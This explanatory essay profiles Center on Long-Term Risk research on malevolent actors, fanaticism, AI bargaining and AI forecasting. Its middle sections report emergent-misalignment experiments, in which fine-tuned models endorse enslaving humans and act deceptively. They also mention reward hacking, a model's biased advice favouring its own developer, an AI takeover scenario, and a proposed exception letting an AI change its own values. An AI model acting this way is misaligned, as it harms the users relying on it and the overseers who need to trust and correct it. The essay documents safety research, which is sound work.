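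Perhaps the most important objection is that ideology and political conditions explain atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann largely agreed about ideology, which they thought had plausibly influenced history much more. But tens of millions of people were already fighting dangerous ideologies or defending the rule of law, while hardly anyone was working on malevolence. That is a reasonable argument for a small research effort, if somebody can find something useful to do. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

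### From personality to ideology

Althaus has since begun studying the ideologies he once left to others. His newest major work, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, appeared on the EA Forum on 12 February 2026. He wrote it with colleagues including Clare Harris, who analysed its survey. They define fanaticism by its absolute certainty, its division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and its willingness to use any means, including violence.

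By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. A reader objected that this was circular because the count included only intentional killing. Althaus replied that people also kill on purpose for other reasons, such as money or strategic advantage, and that two of the ten cases were not mainly fanatical. This answers the objection, but the exact percentages still depend on many judgements about motives, made by writers who say they are not historians and are uncertain about many of their classifications.

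The survey asked people in six countries about eternal punishment. Some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. People who gave all three answers made up 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

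These numbers are startling, but they come from only 1,084 of 2,980 respondents. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, gave inconsistent answers or admitted to not answering honestly. The filter was sensible, since inattentive people inflate the figures, but losing almost two-thirds of the sample may have left it unrepresentative of the six countries. Althaus himself calls online surveys on such abstract questions notoriously unreliable. Agreeing with a statement about hell is also weak evidence that someone would create one.

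If even a few such people controlled a very powerful AI, making it obey them would not help. The essay therefore recommends keeping advanced chips and AI systems away from fanatics, preventing coups that use AI, and giving AI systems a wise and benevolent character. Althaus expects deliberate harm to matter more as technology improves, because people will be able to cure disease and end hunger, and the suffering that remains will increasingly reflect what powerful agents want. Daniel's talk had almost the opposite emphasis.

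Althaus is not among CLR's current staff, trustees or advisers. In a reply on the forum, he referred to an unnamed grantmaker as "we". It had planned to give about $30 million that year, expected to give closer to $40 million, and might later give more than $100 million a year. The grantmaker is probably Macroscopic Ventures, which Vollmer co-founded and whose budget and interests match.

### Malicious personas in language models

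CLR's staff made malevolence their second focus area for 2021, after conflict between AI systems. They planned to investigate how an AI could come to want suffering and how to limit the influence of malevolent people. The most striking evidence on AI came several years later from a collaboration that included Niels Warncke, a former machine-learning engineer.

Jan Betley, Warncke and their colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they gave finished models further training on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, the model wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When the researchers then asked about other things, the models sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. The team saw misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases and called the effect emergent misalignment. They first published the work in 2025,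 and *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. So flawed code alone was not the cause. The effect seems to have depended on what sort of character would write such code without being asked.

CLR's researchers explain this with personas, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that rewards one trait in a bundle can bring out the rest. Further experiments fit this idea. In one, Anders Cairns Woodruff, a CLR fellow in 2025, trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture, and on average 15.9% of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned.

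This weakens Daniel's reason for setting deliberate cruelty aside. He was probably right that almost nobody would set out to build a cruel AI, but developers could produce a malicious one by accident while training it for something else. The behavior in these experiments is still far from an s-risk, since the models were inconsistent and hostile answers to test questions do not show a lasting desire to cause suffering.

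Warncke also helped develop a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it when people use the model. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later wrote in capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that it prevented misalignment caused by reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

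The method has limits, some of which CLR's own staff found. Maxime Riché and Warncke showed that a model may tie everything it learns to the added instruction, so that removing the instruction weakens the good trait too. Varying the instruction's wording helped, but suppressed the bad trait less. In later work, Riché and other collaborators found that prompts resembling the original instruction could still bring out the bad trait. Trainers also need to know which trait they want to suppress.

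Warncke set out the wider reasoning in CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*. He argues that if an AI is misaligned, it would be better for it to be indifferent to people than to wish them harm, and he explicitly compares AIs with powerful humans. CLR's earlier empirical work had concentrated on conflict, and Warncke gives more attention than it did to spite, sadism and a desire to punish. He concedes in a footnote that the persona account fits training in following instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so it may explain less about systems whose behaviour depends heavily on that kind of reinforcement learning.

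In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decided to concentrate its empirical research on malevolent personas. Its publications earlier that year had dealt more generally with how models pick up personality traits. One project, led by Betley and Johannes Treutlein with contributions from Warncke, found that Claude Opus 4.8 estimated a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when a user was thinking of investing in its developer, Anthropic, than in OpenAI. Such bias matters to anyone who relies on a model's advice but has little to do with extreme suffering. Research on malevolent personas is closer to CLR's purpose, though it may interest fewer researchers elsewhere.

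Six of the eight summer fellows that year worked on personas. CLR's staff have also studied whether a model becomes spiteful after training on zero-sum games. That work was still unpublished at the end of 2025.

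## Caspar Oesterheld, Daniel Kokotajlo and Anthony DiGiovanni: bargaining between AI systems, and forecasting

Three other researchers also worked on conflict between AI systems, the subject of Clifton's 2019 agenda. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked at FRI from 2016 to 2018, looked for ways to cooperate that don't depend on agreeing about what is fair. Daniel Kokotajlo studied the danger of making commitments too early, though he is now far better known for forecasting AI. Anthony DiGiovanni studies when agents would agree to bargain in safer ways.

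### Cooperation between agents who never meet

In 2017 Oesterheld published a long paper at FRI, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, on what researchers now call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If the two think almost exactly alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so deciding to cooperate is good evidence that the other will too. Oesterheld applied this reasoning to a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things.

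In an example with invented numbers, some of these agents care about preventing suffering and an equal number care about art. Each can produce 10 units of what it values or, because of where it lives, 15 units of what the other group values. Both groups get more of what they value if everyone helps the other group, but nobody can make a promise or check that others keep one. If an agent who wants to prevent suffering decides to help, its decision is evidence that more art lovers will help, each preventing 15 units of suffering. It is also evidence that more agents with its own values will help, each preventing 10 fewer units. So helping serves the agent's goals better unless its decision is more than one and a half times as strong a sign of what like-minded agents do as of what art lovers do.

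Many decision theorists reject the approach because they think people should choose based on what their choices cause, and helping causes nothing to happen on a distant planet. Those who accept it still have to guess what distant agents want and how closely their reasoning resembles ours, and nobody has data on either. Little detailed advice therefore follows from ECL, but it gives people who care mostly about suffering a reason to respect other goals, even when nobody can reciprocate.

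### New instructions for the delegates

After FRI, Oesterheld began a doctorate at Duke University with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. CLR's current work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) began with their paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). SPIs are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off.

In their main example, the Demand Game, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each government leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the country that chooses the row, and the second is for the country that chooses the column.

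| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Refraining with an army is better than either unarmed option, whatever the other side does, so neither commission will go unarmed. That leaves the four cells at the top left. If only one side demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −5. Each side wants to demand it while the other gives way, and even clever commissions may misjudge each other.

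The governments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they don't need to. Each tells its commission to raise no army, to choose only between demanding the desert and refraining, and to treat both sides demanding it as worth −5 to each. The commissions now face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, each side actually gets 1, because there is no war. The other results stay the same.

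Suppose each commission demands the desert one time in six, which is the equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Each country then gets about 0.83 on average under the old instructions and 1 under the new ones. If one side always demands the desert and the other always refrains, the new instructions change nothing.

A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. Tobias Baumann, now a CLR trustee, described the idea in 2018. Designers give an AI an extra, harmless goal, such as preventing the existence of some meaningless object. Anyone who wants to extort something from the AI can then threaten to make the object instead of threatening people, and if they carry out the threat, nobody suffers. The AI has to give in to these threats about as often as it would to threats against people, because extortionists would go back to threatening people if it gave in less often.

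### Getting the other side to agree

This arrangement is safe only if each side can trust the other's instructions. A commission that secretly raised an army would get 5 and leave its unarmed neighbour with −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that each side can see the other's instructions and that the instructions are binding. These are strong assumptions, though they may be more realistic for AI systems, whose code others might inspect, than for countries.

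One reply is to use promises that others can check afterwards, the subject of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither swerves, both get −9. Before playing, they promise to act in a set way on what they write, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. If both write "dare", a lottery picks either the crash or mutual swerving, which gives each player −2 on average. If only one writes "dare", that player still gets 5, but a side payment raises the other's payoff from 1 to 3. The reasons for daring or swerving are the same as before, so the players needn't agree on who would have won. Everyone can see the slips and check whether the players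 keep their promises, but something must still make them do so.

Even a side that believes the instructions may not want to accept them. If war becomes less harmful, a government may appoint a more aggressive commission, much as a well-insured driver may take less care, and the other side might then have been better off refusing. Because the new instructions copy the old payoffs, they give the commissions no reason to demand more, but they don't constrain what a government does when it knows they are coming. Oesterheld has also pointed out that the theory has a gap, because an arrangement that beats the default may not beat every other arrangement the parties could choose. DiGiovanni restates this point in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

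Oesterheld moved with Conitzer to Carnegie Mellon University. As of late 2026, he is still a doctoral student there and Assistant Director of its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. He also advises CLR and mentors its summer fellows. His co-author Nathaniel Sauerberg was a fellow in 2022.

### Kokotajlo and the race to commit

Kokotajlo joined CLR in 2020. In 2019, he had written about what he called commitment races, which the game of chicken illustrates. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. Each driver therefore has a reason to throw the wheel away first, before thinking it through, and if both do so, they crash.

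DiGiovanni describes a version with two AI systems, each of which can build a successor that will demand 60% of a resource and cannot back down. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that these add up to 120%. Each could instead promise to back down if the other has already committed, but an AI known to back down invites large demands, so each may prefer a promise with no exceptions.

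The danger depends a good deal on the delay. If everyone can see a commitment immediately, whoever comes second can give way, which is unfair but not catastrophic. An agent might also resolve never to reward others for committing early to exploit it. That removes the advantage of hurrying, but the resolution is itself an early commitment, and two agents with different ideas of what counts as exploitation could still end up in conflict.

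At CLR, Kokotajlo also wrote about when transformative AI might arrive. He argued in 2020 that economic growth was a poor measure of AI progress, because people could lose control of the future to AI before growth sped up. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he argued that researchers with a trillion times more computing power could probably build transformative AI, and took this as a reason to expect it fairly soon.

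Kokotajlo's best-known piece from those years, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. His mistakes included expecting American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, when they came in 2022, expecting AI to beat people at Diplomacy three years later than it did, and predicting a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander later worked with Kokotajlo and is a sympathetic judge, but he lists specific mistakes.

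Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in early 2022 and worked there on scenario planning. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, although refusing put his shares at risk. When the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. He also called for more openness from the leading AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project, the small non-profit he now directs.

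### *AI 2027* and its forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the project's first big publication, came out on 3 April 2025 and imagined the next few years in detail. In the plot, as summarised in AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, AI agents spread by 2026, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and late that year it begins to improve itself explosively. In one ending AI takes over, and in the other things turn out fairly well. To prevent a common misunderstanding, Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

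In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. In August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that overall progress was 70–90% as fast as predicted.

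Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved earlier during 2026. One of his milestones is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

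Then METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now expect that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to build AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

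So the scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on most measures, but it may have predicted too little on the one most central to its plot, the speed-up from AI. That speed-up is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive version of the model, put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November below 4%, and he and his colleagues have not settled why the model was wrong. But the new dates also rest on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates, which point to late 2027, and on staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which point to mid-2028.

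Kokotajlo gave similar odds in a conversation published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that better AI researchers would set off a runaway improvement within three years without much more computing power or data. Kokotajlo thought this was more likely than not.

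The group has moved from making predictions to recommending policy. In July 2026, *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, described how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. By November the group was calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo remains an adviser to CLR and still works with its staff on commitment races.

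### DiGiovanni on secrets and demands

DiGiovanni has a master's degree in statistics from the University of Michigan. After his CLR fellowship he received a grant, and he later joined the staff. His paper with Clifton, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), is about conflicts that start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. State A wins with probability 80% if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, so a strong A expects 70 from war and a weak A expects 30. State B thinks the two cases are equally likely. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts, leaving B with 70, while a strong A fights, leaving B with 10 on average. The low offer is worth 40 to B on average, so B makes it, and half the time there is a war.

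A strong A could prevent this by proving its strength. But the proof might also reveal weak points in its defences and cut its chance of winning to 50%. War would then be worth only 40 to it, and B could offer little more than that. So A discloses nothing and fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for A to disclose the information only if B has already committed not to exploit it, for example by promising to offer 71 to a strong A whatever else it learns. They proved that, under certain conditions, computer agents that can make such commitments can reach efficient outcomes without a trusted mediator. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the practical objection that the agents have to reveal their source code.

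DiGiovanni then asked why anyone would accept an SPI. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), he, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied programs that renegotiate when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni later gave an example in which A demands half of the influence over a future AI's values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both still make these demands, but when the demands clash, each proposes that they struggle for control without the device. Because the proposals match, they do so.

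The three researchers found conditions under which each agent would choose this for itself. One important safeguard is that an agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part, so taking part doesn't weaken the counterpart's position. DiGiovanni is unsure whether this is enough. An agent might demand 60% in either case only because it expects the SPI to soften any conflict. Had it known that the other side would refuse to take part, it might have demanded 50%. The proofs also assume that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation.

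### The SPI agenda

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without CLR's help. His April 2026 agenda addresses the remaining risk that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will mistakenly rule out SPIs. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for that case and thinks it would add very little risk. A company's safety staff might disagree, since the exception would let an AI change its own values once nobody is left to ask.

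The work has three streams. The first is testing whether current models recommend rash commitments or reason badly about SPIs. The second is working on the unsolved theory and preparing a case to put to AI companies for keeping the option open. The third is preparing to hand research over to AI assistants, although DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

By July 2026 CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of how willing models are to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The accompanying guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow, the next steps and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and isn't sure how much they would reveal about future systems. CLR also said "very limited capacity"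 was holding the agenda back. In August it ran a four-week online course, partly to find people to hire.

In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) keeps the same strategy. He wants the AI systems CLR can influence to use SPIs, and their counterparts to be willing to join in. He worries that a surrogate goal might work only if an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. He is still asking experts for advice and wouldn't be surprised if the priorities changed.

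DiGiovanni's public case for the work partly addresses a doubt he shared with Clifton, that nobody can tell whether such efforts do more good than harm. He calls SPIs "unusually robust" because they leave each side's demands unchanged, so they should neither make conflict more likely by raising demands nor make anyone easier to exploit by lowering them. He adds that this holds only if all else is equal, and that attempts to change how models behave could have large and harmful side effects. His argument addresses two known ways the work could backfire, but Clifton's doubt also covers effects nobody has thought of.

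*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper that DiGiovanni wrote with Sylvester Kollin, Clifton and Macé, is harder to reconcile with his job. It explores setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding on the basis of the rest. According to the abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, this favours helping in the near term over longtermism. Most of those whom SPIs might protect would live in the far future, so anyone who used this method and was clueless about the effects on them would set aside the main reason for working on SPIs.
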